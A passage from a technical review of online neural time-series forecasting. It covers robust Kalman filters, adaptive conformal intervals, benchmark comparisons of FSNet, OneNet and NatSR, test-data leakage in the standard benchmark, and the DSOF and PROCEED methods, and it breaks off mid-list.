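The proposition also assumes a form of monotonicity, which roughly means that the expected natural gradient must weaken steadily as the weights approach the optimum. The Student's t loss violates this condition even for a single level, because its score rises as a large error shrinks. With v = 5 and s = 1, the score is 0.30 at an error of 20 and 0.57 at an error of 10. De Punder and colleagues likewise conclude that a closely related guarantee doesn't cover the Student's t level model. The average update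 may still point toward the optimum, as it does if the noise is symmetric with a single peak and η is small, but the proposition doesn't prove this for the loss that NatSR uses.

Deep networks violate the condition for another reason. If two sets of weights are both optimal, the condition implies that the expected gradient is zero everywhere on the line between them. Swapping two hidden units turns one optimal set of weights into another, but the network halfway between them has two identical units and generally forecasts worse.

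The best weights in the proposition are also those for the observation that has just arrived, but a forecaster needs good weights for the next one. If the forecast is 100 and the true level is about to fall from 110 to 95, updating the forecast to 105 halves its distance from the current level but doubles its distance from the next one. De Punder and colleagues show that small score-driven updates also improve the fit to the next observation if the expected scores for the two observations point in similar directions, which is likely when drift is slow.

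A companion proposition extends the claim from the weights to the forecasts. It assumes that any change in the weights near the optimum changes the outputs by a proportionate amount. A network with more weights than outputs cannot satisfy this assumption for a single input, because some changes to its weights leave the outputs the same. The proof also shows only that the distance in the outputs grows by less than a constant factor, while the proposition states that it shrinks.

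### Robust Kalman filters

The Kalman filter sets its gain without looking at the size of the surprise. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, prove that a single bad reading can therefore distort its estimate without limit. Their alternative, the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), gives surprising readings less weight. In one version, the filter replaces the noise variance r with

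r(1 + e²/c²)

where c is a threshold. They prove that this limits the influence of any single reading.

With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the ordinary filter settles at a gain of 0.095, so an error of 20 moves its level by 1.9. With c = 3, the weighted filter treats the same reading as if its noise variance were 45 and moves its level by 0.05. An error of 1 moves the weighted filter's level by 0.086 instead of 0.095, so the weighting only slightly reduces updates in quiet periods.

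When the weighted filter discounts a reading, its uncertainty about the level grows, which raises the gain for later readings. After a lasting jump of 20, it still needs about 50 readings to close half the gap, compared with seven for the ordinary filter. A second version ignores every reading beyond a fixed threshold. After a large enough jump, it can reject all new readings indefinitely, because the threshold depends only on the measurement noise and doesn't widen as uncertainty grows. Duran-Martin and colleagues say their method doesn't handle outliers in the true state, which include such jumps.

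The filter can also train small neural networks by treating their weights as the state. Duran-Martin and colleagues tested this on standard regression data after replacing 10% of the targets with random values between −50 and 50. Both versions of the filter had lower median errors than online training with a variant of Adam and took less time per observation. The data were shuffled first, so the experiment tested resistance to outliers but not adaptation to drift. In a separate simulation of the atmosphere, a filter that clipped large errors performed about as well as one that discounted them, but was more sensitive to the choice of threshold.

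### Bounded updates with a coverage guarantee

Limiting the size of an update does not guarantee accurate point forecasts, because demand can always jump further than the forecaster can follow. It does give a guarantee for prediction intervals, which holds for any sequence of data.

A prediction interval is a range intended to contain the next value with a chosen frequency, say 90%. Conformal inference sets its width from past forecast errors. If 90% of recent errors were below 15, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 15. This works as long as future errors resemble past ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed that assumption by adjusting the assumed miss rate α after each observation:

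new α = old α + η(0.1 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α by 0.9η, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α by 0.1η. A reading of 2,000 counts as one miss, the same as a reading just outside the interval, so the update can never exceed η.

The guarantee follows from simple accounting. If α falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so α rises again. If α exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α falls. It therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Over T observations, the total change in α is η times the sum of (0.1 − miss), and because that total can't be large, the average miss rate has to be close to 0.1. If α starts at 0.1, the difference is at most

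(0.9 + η)/(ηT)

With η = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the average miss rate over a year of half-hourly readings is within about one percentage point of the target, no matter how the data change. Raising η to 0.05 reduces this margin to about a tenth of a point.

The larger learning rate gives a tighter guarantee but much less stable intervals. With η = 0.05, three misses in a row take α from 0.1 to −0.035 and make the next interval infinite. With η = 0.005, it takes 23 misses in a row to produce an infinite interval, and the intervals are too narrow during that time. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound under which the best learning rate is proportional to the square root of the drift in the ideal α, but they note that operators can't apply this directly because the drift is unknown. Their 2022 follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution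 Shifts*, gives bounds for shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They present four stocks for which intervals with a fixed α clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals kept their two-year average coverage within the range that chance alone would produce, and they also performed well on the other eight stocks.

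Intervals can have correct coverage without being useful. A method that gives an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has 90% coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports a less extreme case in simulations with an abrupt shift. In one setting with a target of 90%, four standard forecasters with adaptive intervals covered 91% to 96% of values, with average widths of 3.9 to 6.3. A method that also revised its past errors after each model update covered 90.5% with an average width of 2.9. The bounded update corrected the coverage in every case, but the intervals were narrow only when the forecaster had adapted to the shift.

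## Benchmark experiments: neural forecasters that update at every step

*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu et al., 2022) introduced the test that most experiments on online neural forecasters now follow.

### The standard test

The researcher trains a network on the first quarter of a series (the warm-up phase) and runs the online loop over the rest. At each step, the network takes the last 60 values of every variable as input, forecasts the next 1, 24 or 48 steps, and makes one update. The score is the average error over the whole online phase, including any period before the network has adapted. After each forecast, the program reveals the true values for the entire horizon at once, which leaks test data into training (see the next section).

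Most papers use the same few data sets. The ETT series contain the oil temperature and six load measurements of two electricity transformers over two years. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly readings, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 contain readings from the same two transformers every 15 minutes. ECL contains the electricity use of 321 customers from 2012 to 2014. Traffic contains the occupancy of freeways around San Francisco, with 862 variables, and WTH contains hourly weather measurements from the United States. The usual network is a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides small filters along the series to pick out patterns.

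### Experience replay and DER++

The simplest baseline is online gradient descent, which updates the network on the newest example alone. An example is one input window together with the values that followed it. Experience replay adds old examples. The program keeps a buffer of, say, 500 of them, draws eight at random after each observation, and takes a gradient step on

loss on the new example + λ × (sum of the losses on the eight stored examples)

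where λ sets the importance of the past. In July, the buffer still contains some January evenings. An update that would spoil the January forecasts raises the second term, so the gradient of that term partly cancels the update.

The usual way to fill the buffer is reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full, the nth example enters with probability 500/n and replaces a random stored one, which gives every example so far the same chance of being in the buffer. After 10,000 observations, only about a tenth of the stored examples come from the last 1,000. This helps the model remember old regimes, but after a real drift most of the stored targets are wrong for the new regime, and training on them slows adaptation.

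DER++, a variant from 2020, also stores the forecast the network made for each example at the time. It adds a third term to the loss, which grows as the network's current forecast for a stored input moves away from the stored forecast. This trains the network to stay close to its earlier forecasts as well as to fit the earlier data.

Replay can help even if no old regime returns, because averaging the gradient over nine examples instead of using one reduces its noise. If the examples are independent, the variance falls from σ² to σ²/9. Pham and colleagues mention this advantage. A lower error with replay is therefore evidence of stability in at least one of its two senses, but it doesn't show which.

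### FSNet: adapters driven by averaged gradients

Pham and colleagues' own method, FSNet (Fast and Slow learning Network), adds a second and faster way for the network to change. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the TCN's weights slowly. In addition, every layer has an adapter, which works as follows at each step:

1. Update a running average of the layer's gradient: average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new gradient.
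2. Feed this average into a small network, which turns it into a short list of coefficients.
3. Multiply the layer's weights by some of the coefficients and its outputs by the others.

The layer can thus respond to roughly the last ten gradients with a change larger than η times their size. The small network learns how strong this response should be, and FSNet has no step for detecting drift.

Each layer also has a memory of 32 slots, which hold past coefficients instead of past data. FSNet decides when to use this memory by computing a second gradient average that covers only the last one or two steps. If the two averages point in nearly opposite directions (a cosine below −0.75), the data distribution has probably changed. FSNet then finds the two stored sets of coefficients most similar to the current ones, mixes them in with a weight of 25%, and writes the current coefficients back into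 those slots. This lets the network reuse an adjustment it learned last Saturday, for example, instead of learning it again this Saturday.

Over five runs, FSNet had an MSE of 0.115 on ETTm1 at horizon 24, compared with 0.196 for DER++, 0.202 for replay and 0.258 for online gradient descent. Its error was 55% lower than gradient descent's on this series, 39% lower on the weather data and 17% lower on ETTh2. Part of the gap may come from the size of the baseline's network. Pham and colleagues gave gradient descent a network with 3.7 million weights instead of 1.0 million so that every method had the same memory budget, but they also argue that smaller networks learn faster online.

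They also tested FSNet with parts removed. The table gives the MSE at horizon 24. S-Abrupt is a simulated series that cycles through three simple autoregressive processes, switching every 1,000 steps. In the last column, the network learns the coefficients directly, without the averaged gradients.

| Data | FSNet | Without memory | Without memory or averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.860 |
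| Traffic | 0.362 | 0.355 | 0.463 |
| S-Abrupt | 1.299 | 1.390 | 3.727 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the fast adapters. The memory helps on S-Abrupt, where regimes return by design, and on ETTh2 at horizon 48, where it lowers the error from 0.924 to 0.846. It makes almost no difference on the two recorded series in the table. Adding experience replay to FSNet reduced the ETTh2 error from 0.687 to 0.650.

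On S-Abrupt, FSNet's error is lower 24 steps ahead (1.299) than one step ahead (1.391), even though the current value of the series has almost no influence on its value 24 steps later. Training on 24 targets at a time reduces gradient noise, and the early release of the true values probably also helps.

### OneNet: two networks and learned weights

*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) combines two networks. One models each variable's history separately, and the other models the relations among variables. Both update at every step, and the final forecast is a weighted average of their forecasts.

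The weights have a slow part and a fast part. The slow part follows the exponential-weights rule, which reacts late if one network has been better for a long time. The fast part is a correction that a third, small network learns from recent results and adds to the slow weights. In tests reported in the appendix to *OneNet*, varying the slow part's learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1 changed the error on ETTh2 by only 2%. Raising the correction's learning rate across the same range increased the error from 0.64 to 0.90, so the weights can also follow noise.

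*OneNet* reports an average MSE 53% lower than that of the best earlier method. ECL largely determines this average because its errors are far larger than those on the other data sets. The appendix gives full figures for a simpler version of OneNet built from two plain TCNs. This version's average MSE over four data sets and three horizons is 1.25, compared with 2.52 for a single TCN, but ECL accounts for 95% of that reduction. On the other three data sets, the average MSE falls by 20%.

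A single network also achieves most of the gain on ECL. A TCN that treats the 321 customers separately reduces the average error from 8.7 to 4.9, and combining the two networks reduces it to 3.9. With so many customers, an ordinary TCN probably learns relations among them that don't last. Removing those relations is an architectural choice that helps however large the updates are.

### The 2026 comparison on seven data sets

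Urettini and colleagues compared these methods with their own, NatSR, which limits the size of its updates. They split each series as described earlier (20% for training and 5% for validation) and ran every method three times. Because the online learning rate can determine which method does best, they tuned it for each method in 30 trials on ETTh1 and used the same rate on the other six data sets. The table gives the MASE at horizon 24, with a looser variant of NatSR in the last column.

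| Data | Gradient descent | Replay | DER++ | FSNet | OneNet | NatSR | NatSR, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| ETTh2 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| ETTm1 | 2.19 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.16 | 1.83 |
| ETTm2 | 2.03 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.82 |
| Weather | 1.98 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
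| ECL | 3.12 | 3.21 | 2.89 | 1.42 | 0.92 | 4.01 | 1.41 |
| Traffic | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 0.87 |

Standard NatSR has the lowest error of the six main methods at every horizon on the four ETT series and the weather data. On ETTm1, its error is 20% lower than FSNet's and 47% lower than gradient descent's. On ECL and Traffic, it has the highest error of the six. For one-step-ahead forecasts on ECL, its error is 3.53, compared with 1.67 for gradient descent and 0.64 for OneNet.

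The comparison between NatSR and gradient descent isn't like for like, because their running times and loss functions differ. NatSR took about eight times as long on ETTm1 (575 seconds against 73), and gradient descent could have made several updates per observation in that time. MASE is based on absolute error, so it suits methods that train on something close to absolute error, but gradient descent, replay and DER++ trained on squared error. Training on absolute instead of squared error improved FSNet's score on ECL from 2.99 to 1.42 but worsened it slightly on ETTm1, from 1.39 to 1.45. Against the squared-error version, NatSR's lead on ETTm1 narrows to 17%.

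The comparison omits the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. At horizon 1, NatSR has a MASE of 1.01 on ETTh2, 1.12 on ETTm2 and 1.04 on the weather data, and the other five methods score higher. A MASE above 1 means that the error is larger than the naive forecast's average error on the training data. The naive forecast might therefore predict the next step about as well on three of the five data sets where NatSR leads. This is uncertain because the online phase may have been more volatile than the training period, and Urettini and colleagues don't report the naive forecast's error there.

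### Which parts of NatSR help

Urettini and colleagues removed replay and the changing scale in turn, again at horizon 24. Percentages are increases in error over the full method.

| Data | Full NatSR | Without replay | Without changing scale | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.97 | 1.10 (13%) | 1.02 (5%) | 1.15 (19%) |
| ETTm1 | 1.16 | 1.29 (11%) | 1.22 (5%) | 1.34 (16%) |
| Weather | 1.25 | 1.35 (8%) | 1.32 (6%) | 1.40 (12%) |

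Both parts help on all three series, and replay helps more. Their separate effects roughly add up to the joint effect on the two ETT series and exceed it on the weather data. These figures don't support the synergy that Urettini and colleagues see, in which the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones.

Even without both parts, NatSR scores 1.34 on ETTm1, compared with 2.19 for gradient descent. About four fifths of its advantage must therefore come from the remaining parts, mainly the natural gradient and the Student's t loss. No experiment separates the effects of these two. Running gradient descent with an absolute-error or Huber loss would have been an easy way to find out how much the loss contributes.

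The limit on the update norm may contribute little to accuracy on these series. Raising the degrees of freedom v from 50 to 500 makes the limit about three times looser, but changed the MASE by only −0.002 on ETTh1, −0.003 on ETTm1 and +0.030 on the weather data. The regularization constant, which also affects the limit, had a larger effect. Raising it from 0.14 to 1.5 added between 0.09 and 0.15 to the MASE. But this constant also shrinks ordinary updates, so the result mostly shows that overly small steps increase the error.

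Urettini and colleagues found the clearest evidence that the limit helps in ten runs on a simulated sine wave with added outliers. With ordinary gradient descent, an outlier made the gradients about ten times larger than usual, and the forecasts took several steps to recover. NatSR's updates stayed close to their normal size. The recorded series may contain too few such outliers for the limit to affect the average score.

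### Why NatSR does badly on load and traffic

Urettini and colleagues attribute the poor results on ECL and Traffic to large, sudden and lasting shifts, after which cautious updates and old memories hurt performance. In their terms, plasticity matters more than stability on these data sets. They point out that these are the only data sets on which gradient descent beats replay at any horizon.

That evidence is weak. Gradient descent does better at horizon 24 on both data sets, by 3% on ECL and 2% on Traffic, but replay does better at the other three horizons tested. DER++ retains the past more strongly than plain replay, so it should have done worse if memory were the problem, but it beats gradient descent in all five comparisons.

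The looser variant seems to provide stronger support. It reduces the error from 4.01 to 1.41 on ECL and from 1.14 to 0.87 on Traffic, the best score in that row, but raises it on the other five datasets. One would expect this pattern if some series need larger updates than others. However, the variant both raises v to 500 and passes the natural gradient through AdamW, a version of Adam. Raising v alone had almost no effect on ETTm1, so AdamW must account for most of the increase in error there from 1.16 to 1.83.

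With AdamW, NatSR also scores almost the same as plain replay on the five data sets where the standard version leads (for example, 1.83 against 1.82 on ETTm1). Adam rescales each weight's step, which probably undoes much of the natural gradient's scaling. The looser variant may therefore do worse on these data sets because it loses the natural gradient's benefit, rather than because its updates are too large.

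NatSR's weaker results on ECL and Traffic could have other explanations. These datasets have by far the most variables, as Urettini and colleagues note, and NatSR uses a single scale s for all variables. A scale that suits a large factory's forecast errors would be wrong for a small shop's, unless normalization makes the errors similar. The learning rate could also be responsible, because it came from ETTh1, which has seven variables. Pham and colleagues used a rate three times as high on ECL and Traffic as on other datasets. Tuning NatSR's learning rate on ECL would test the plasticity explanation directly. If a higher rate closed the gap with the same limit and buffer, the method itself wouldn't be too cautious.

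### Methods that separate kinds of drift

Several recent methods try to avoid a single compromise between fast and slow updates by treating each kind of drift differently. The three described below use different, in some cases stricter, test rules than Pham and colleagues, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

*Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes lasting drift from brief deviations such as holidays. Its method, LEAF, represents the network's last layers with a short vector, which it updates once per period (12 days for ETTh2 and a week for ETTm1). For lasting drift, a recurrent network predicts the next period's vector from those of recent periods. If the best parameters have been moving steadily in one direction, this removes lag that no choice of η could remove. For brief deviations, LEAF makes a small extra adjustment for each forecast.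 The true values aren't available yet, so it uses a learned loss function that doesn't need them.

LEAF discards the extra adjustment after each forecast, so an outlier can spoil one forecast without changing the parameters used for the next. Across six data sets and five types of network, LEAF's error was 14.4% lower than the second-best method's. But with PatchTST on ETTm1, LEAF did worse than retraining the last layers on all past data in every period, with an MSE of 0.667 compared with 0.641.

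Hong and colleagues designed DynaME around their distinction between recurring and new drift. At each step, the method looks for the strongest cycles in recent data, such as daily or weekly ones. For each cycle, it fits a small linear forecaster to a few past examples spaced one cycle apart. It fits these forecasters from scratch each time, so they have no old parameters to forget. A general forecaster, which learns by gradient descent, runs alongside them, and another network weights all the forecasts.

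New drift makes the past cycles misleading, so DynaME compares its latest known error with a running average and moves weight to the general forecaster when the two differ sharply. The rule squares the difference, so a sudden fall in error also triggers it, and it can't distinguish a single outlier from a new regime. With PatchTST on ETTm1 at horizon 24, DynaME had an MSE of 0.439, against 0.494 for PROCEED and 0.524 for gradient descent. Without the fallback to the general forecaster, DynaME's error on ETTh2 rises from 1.676 to 1.906, which is worse than PROCEED's 1.711.

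*Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating old patterns from new ones. It keeps a different forecaster for each recurring pattern and recognizes the pattern by the mean and spread of recent values. Only the closest forecaster makes the forecast and learns from it, so updates on summer data can't damage the winter forecaster. If the recent mean is more than three standard deviations from the closest forecaster's mean, the method copies that forecaster and trains the copy on the new pattern, at first with a different learning rate.

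For a TCN, the pool reduced the MSE by 8% on average over eight data sets. Results ranged from a 24% reduction on exchange rates to a 1% increase on the weather data, with no change on Traffic. The reductions were usually smaller for newer networks. On ETTm1, they were 18% for the TCN, 5% for PatchTST and 0.3% for SegRNN.

The method recognizes patterns by their mean and spread, so it can miss changes in timing. If a household starts to use the same amount of electricity at different hours, both statistics may stay the same, and the method will then keep training the old forecaster on the new pattern. The method also deletes a forecaster once its idle time exceeds a set multiple of the number of forecasts it has made. A winter forecaster that is used for three months and then is idle for nine is kept only if that multiple is at least 3.

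### What tuning and the choice of data leave uncertain

The differences between methods are often smaller than the effect of the learning rate. The appendix to *OneNet* gives OneNet's MSE at horizon 48 with different learning rates for its two networks.

| Learning rate η | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.585 | 0.152 | 0.171 | 3.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.656 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 2.52 |
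| 0.0001 | 2.994 | 0.464 | 0.331 | 4.95 |

The best of these rates is 0.01 on ETTh2 and the weather data but 0.001 on ETTm1 and ECL. If OneNet were tuned on ETTh2 and then run on ETTm1, its error would be 37% higher than with the best rate for ETTm1, a larger difference than that between many of the methods above. Urettini and colleagues chose the rate for every method on ETTh1, which gives each the same opportunity for tuning but favors methods whose best rate on ETTh1 also works well on the other series.

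The results on the ETT series are less independent than they look. Urettini and colleagues tuned each method on a complete online run of ETTh1, the same data they later used for scoring. ETTm1 covers the same electrical transformer at a finer time resolution, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 also share a transformer. The five data sets on which NatSR leads therefore come from only two transformers and a set of weather stations. An operator would have to choose the rate from past data only, and Urettini and colleagues warn that the chosen rate could become unsuitable after a later regime change.

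The best network also depends on the data. In the appendix to *OneNet*, a PatchTST that never updates has a lower average MSE (1.62) than a TCN that updates at every step (2.46). This ranking again depends on ECL. On the other three data sets, the updated TCN has a lower average MSE (0.45) than the fixed PatchTST (0.88).

Repeating a run with a different random seed doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run encounters the same drift and each series contains only a few large changes. In Urettini and colleagues' three runs on ETTm1 at horizon 24, the standard deviation of NatSR's MASE was only 0.016, but this reflects only the variation between seeds. Pham and colleagues observed that drift in most of their data sets seemed to occur mainly in the first 40% of the series, and that the later half was fairly stationary. A method that handles two or three early shifts well can therefore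 lead for the rest of the test, even if it would handle the next shift badly.

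## Re-run experiments: delayed answers and leaked test data

Most of the scores at horizons 24 and 48 in the previous section come from a test in which models train on the same values they are later scored on forecasting. Two papers identified this flaw separately and re-ran older methods without it: *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) and *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2025). Errors rose in the re-runs, often severalfold, and the ranking of the methods changed.

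### Which values leak

Suppose a model makes a 24-step forecast of hourly demand at noon.

| Time | What an operator knows | What the usual benchmark does |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 today | Demand up to 12:00 | Forecasts 13:00 today to 12:00 tomorrow |
| 13:00 today | One more value | Trains on all 24 values up to 12:00 tomorrow, then forecasts 14:00 today to 13:00 tomorrow |
| 12:00 tomorrow | All 24 values | Has already used them 23 hours earlier |

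The forecast made at 13:00 covers 24 values, and the model has just trained on 23 of them. Only the value for 13:00 tomorrow is new. At a horizon of H, the benchmark leaks H − 1 of the H values at each step, or 47 out of 48 at the longest horizon in most of these papers. At a horizon of 1 it leaks nothing, because the noon forecast covers only 13:00, the true value really is available at 13:00, and the next forecast covers only 14:00.

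Lau and colleagues describe the same computation with a later clock. A program running at noon tomorrow takes inputs that end at 13:00 today and "forecasts" the 24 hours up to 13:00 tomorrow, 23 of which have already passed. On this reading the program never uses future data, but only one of its 24 values is a forecast. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for a different task, gives a general rule that covers both readings. Each target has an availability time, the earliest moment by which everything it summarizes has happened, and a model may not use the target before then. (Large forecasters can also see test data during pretraining, a separate problem that *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines.)

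Leakage can produce scores that no real forecaster could reach. Suppose demand follows a random walk whose hourly changes have variance 1. The best real forecast for every later hour is the current value, and its squared error averages 12.5 over the next 24 hours. In the usual benchmark, a model could forecast the average of the leaked window it has just trained on, with an average squared error of only 4.0. The model has to fit that window quickly to benefit this much, so the flaw favors large updates, and a learning rate tuned on this benchmark is likely to be too high for real use.

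In the corrected test, a model at time t takes inputs up to t, forecasts the next H values, and trains only on values that have arrived. The program scores the forecast at t + H.

### How errors and rankings change

Zhao and Shen ran three forecasters with and without leakage. Every update was one gradient step on one example. With leakage, the example was the window from the previous step, and without leakage it was the latest complete window, from H steps earlier. The table gives the MSE at horizon 24, first with leakage and then without.

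| Data | FSNet | OneNet | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.687 → 3.079 | 0.532 → 2.965 | 1.664 → 2.092 |
| ETTm1 | 0.584 → 0.763 | 0.173 → 1.335 | 0.245 → 0.455 |
| Weather | 0.786 → 0.875 | 0.379 → 0.861 | 0.546 → 0.735 |
| ECL | 5.668 → 6.143 | 2.074 → 9.757 | 4.085 → 4.143 |
| Traffic | 0.362 → 0.458 | 0.364 → 0.462 | 0.358 → 0.376 |

With leakage, OneNet has the lowest error on four of the five data sets. Without it, PatchTST has the lowest error on all five, and OneNet is the worst of the three models on ETTm1, ECL and Traffic. Zhao and Shen attribute OneNet's worse ranking without leakage to its many parameters, which make it more likely to overfit each new example.

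They report that removing leakage raised the error by 107% on average. The 45 increases in their table, which also covers horizons of 48 and 96, average about 180%, largely because of a few very large increases for OneNet, and their median is 59%.

An error that doesn't grow with the horizon suggests leakage. With leakage, PatchTST's error on ETTm1 is 0.245 at horizon 24 and 0.236 at horizon 96. Without it, the error rises from 0.455 to 0.674 over the same horizons.

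When feedback is delayed, updating a model can produce larger errors than leaving it unchanged. In Lau and colleagues' experiments on ETTh2, DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, had an MSE of 2.27 at horizon 24 without updates and 3.04 with delayed gradient steps. At horizon 48, its MSE was 3.39 without updates and 6.25 with them. Zhan and colleagues found a larger relative gap on daily exchange rates, where a plain TCN had an average MSE of 0.54, compared with 2.91 for experience replay and 3.49 for FSNet.

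### Separating old feedback from leakage

Zhao and Shen interpret the difference between their two rules as evidence of drift between the newest usable training example and the forecast. Drift is only part of the explanation, because without leakage the model trains on older data and no longer has access to the test values before forecasting them. Errors would rise even if the data had no drift that updating could follow.

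Comparing two delays that are both long enough to prevent leakage isolates the effect of the data's age. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) make this comparison in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*. Their method keeps a trained forecaster fixed and updates a small correction to its output. They varied the delay before the correction could train on a window, and measured the mean absolute error on data that differed from the training data: a second electrical transformer, influenza records from the COVID-19 period, and New York weather for a model trained on Miami weather.

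| Data and horizon H | No correction | Delay of 1 step | Delay H/2 | Delay H | Delay 2H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 96 | 2.56 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Influenza, 48 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.32 | 1.82 | 2.07 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 1.62 |

Only the last two columns are free of leakage. Between them, the error rises by 85%, 14% and 51% on the three datasets, so older feedback weakens adaptation. At a delay of H, the shortest realistic one, the correction helps greatly on the transformer data but increases the absolute error on the other two. On the weather data, however, it still reduces the squared error from 2.01 to 1.03.

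### What delay does to the choice of update size

The exponential smoothing forecaster shows when old feedback makes large updates harmful. Suppose demand is 100, rises to 120 for 24 hours and then returns to 100. The table compares the total squared error for this temporary rise with the error for a lasting jump of the same size, for forecasts one hour and 24 hours ahead.

| | No updates | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
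|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour rise, 1 hour ahead | 9,600 | 3,875 | 1,067 |
| 24-hour rise, 24 hours ahead | 9,600 | 15,713 | 18,667 |
| Lasting jump, 1 hour ahead | no limit | 2,105 | 533 |
| Lasting jump, 24 hours ahead | no limit | 11,305 | 9,733 |

The fast learner is the most accurate after both changes when forecasting one hour ahead. At 24 hours ahead, every learner misses the whole temporary rise, and those that update then forecast high demand for the following day, after the rise has ended. The fast learner overpredicts that day by more, so its error is almost twice that of a forecaster that never updates.

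After a lasting jump, the fast learner still beats the slow one 24 hours ahead, but its advantage shrinks from 75% to 14% because neither can reduce the first 24 errors. If the level follows a random walk, delay adds the same expected squared error at every learning rate, so the best rate stays the same. Delay therefore favors smaller updates when changes tend to reverse within about one horizon, but not for every kind of drift.

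Lau and colleagues' tests of update frequency fit this pattern on one data set. With PatchTST on ECL, increasing replay updates from one every three observations to three per observation lowered the error at horizon 1 from 2.56 to 2.18, but raised it from 4.78 to 5.17 at horizon 24 and from 6.40 to 7.15 at horizon 48. On ETTh2, the same increase lowered the error at all three horizons, although one update per observation gave an even lower error at horizon 48. In a stretch of ECL with three abrupt changes, models with fewer replay updates did better immediately after each change but remained inaccurate for longer.

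The delay applies to direct forecasting, in which a model forecasts all H values at once. A model that forecasts one step at a time, feeding each forecast back in to predict the next, can train on every new value immediately. But its errors accumulate over the horizon, and Zhao and Shen cite earlier work in which direct forecasting was usually more accurate.

### A slow stream and a fast stream

A model that trains only on complete windows can't learn from the last H − 1 windows. Training on incomplete windows makes that recent data usable, but each update has very little data and may fit noise. Lau and colleagues combine both approaches in DSOF (dual-stream online forecasting). Its teacher model is an ordinary forecaster such as PatchTST, and its student model is a small three-layer network that predicts the teacher's error. The final forecast is the sum of their outputs.

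The slow stream trains both models by experience replay. Its buffer holds only complete windows and discards the oldest when full. After each observation, the program makes one update on a random batch from the buffer, normally 32 windows. Errors fell as the buffer grew to about 300 windows and changed little beyond that. For hourly data, 300 windows cover less than two weeks, so a buffer of that size can't preserve last winter's pattern. Replay probably helps mainly by averaging out noise.

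The fast stream borrows from temporal-difference learning, a method in reinforcement learning that updates an earlier estimate toward the latest observation combined with a later estimate. Suppose the models made a 24-hour forecast at noon. At 13:00 the program does the following:

1. It takes the true value for 13:00.
2. The teacher, with inputs up to 13:00, forecasts the hours from 14:00 onward.
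3. The program joins the true value to the teacher's first 23 forecasts, which gives a provisional answer for all 24 hours.
4. The student trains to bring the noon forecast closer to this answer, while the teacher stays fixed. Each later hour counts less than the one before by a factor γ.

The provisional answer contains no future data, but 23 of its 24 values are the teacher's predictions. If the teacher hasn't adapted to a regime change, the student is trained on the teacher's errors.

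Lau and colleagues tested seven forecasters on ECL, ETTh2, ETTm1, exchange rates, Traffic and weather, at horizons of 1, 24 and 48 and with five random seeds. DSOF had a lower error than the same forecaster without updates in 118 of 126 comparisons and tied in two. Some of the largest gains were over baselines that failed completely. For example, DSOF reduced the error of a fixed FSNet on ECL at horizon 24 from 474 to 5.5. A transformer called iTransformer, run without updates, had the lowest error on ECL at all three horizons, and adding DSOF increased its error.

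The slow stream accounts for most of the improvement. The table gives the MSE on ETTh2 at horizon 24.

| Forecaster | No updates | Fast stream only | Slow stream only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 2.27 | 2.20 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| FSNet | 19.33 | 13.39 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| PatchTST | 5.21 | 4.26 | 2.02 | 1.93 |

Lau and colleagues label the baseline in this comparison as delayed gradient descent, but its figures are identical to those for models without updates. Across three data sets and three horizons, adding the fast stream to the slow one reduced the error in 17 of 27 cases and increased it in seven. No change was much larger than 7%. Zhao and Shen also found that training on all the partial windows as well as the latest complete one brought an insignificant improvement, while the computation for each update rose roughly in proportion to the horizon.

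The student also makes training more stable. Without it, PatchTST's average error on ECL at horizon 1 was about 3,000 instead of 2.2. DSOF takes 31 milliseconds per observation on ECL with DLinear, compared with 6 for a single delayed gradient step.

### PROCEED: adjusting the model before the answer arrives

Although the latest complete training window is H steps old, the model's inputs are current. Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, uses those inputs to estimate how much the data have changed since that window, and adjusts the parameters before making the forecast. At each step, it works as follows:

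1. The forecaster takes one gradient step on the latest complete example, which consists of an input window and the H values that followed it.
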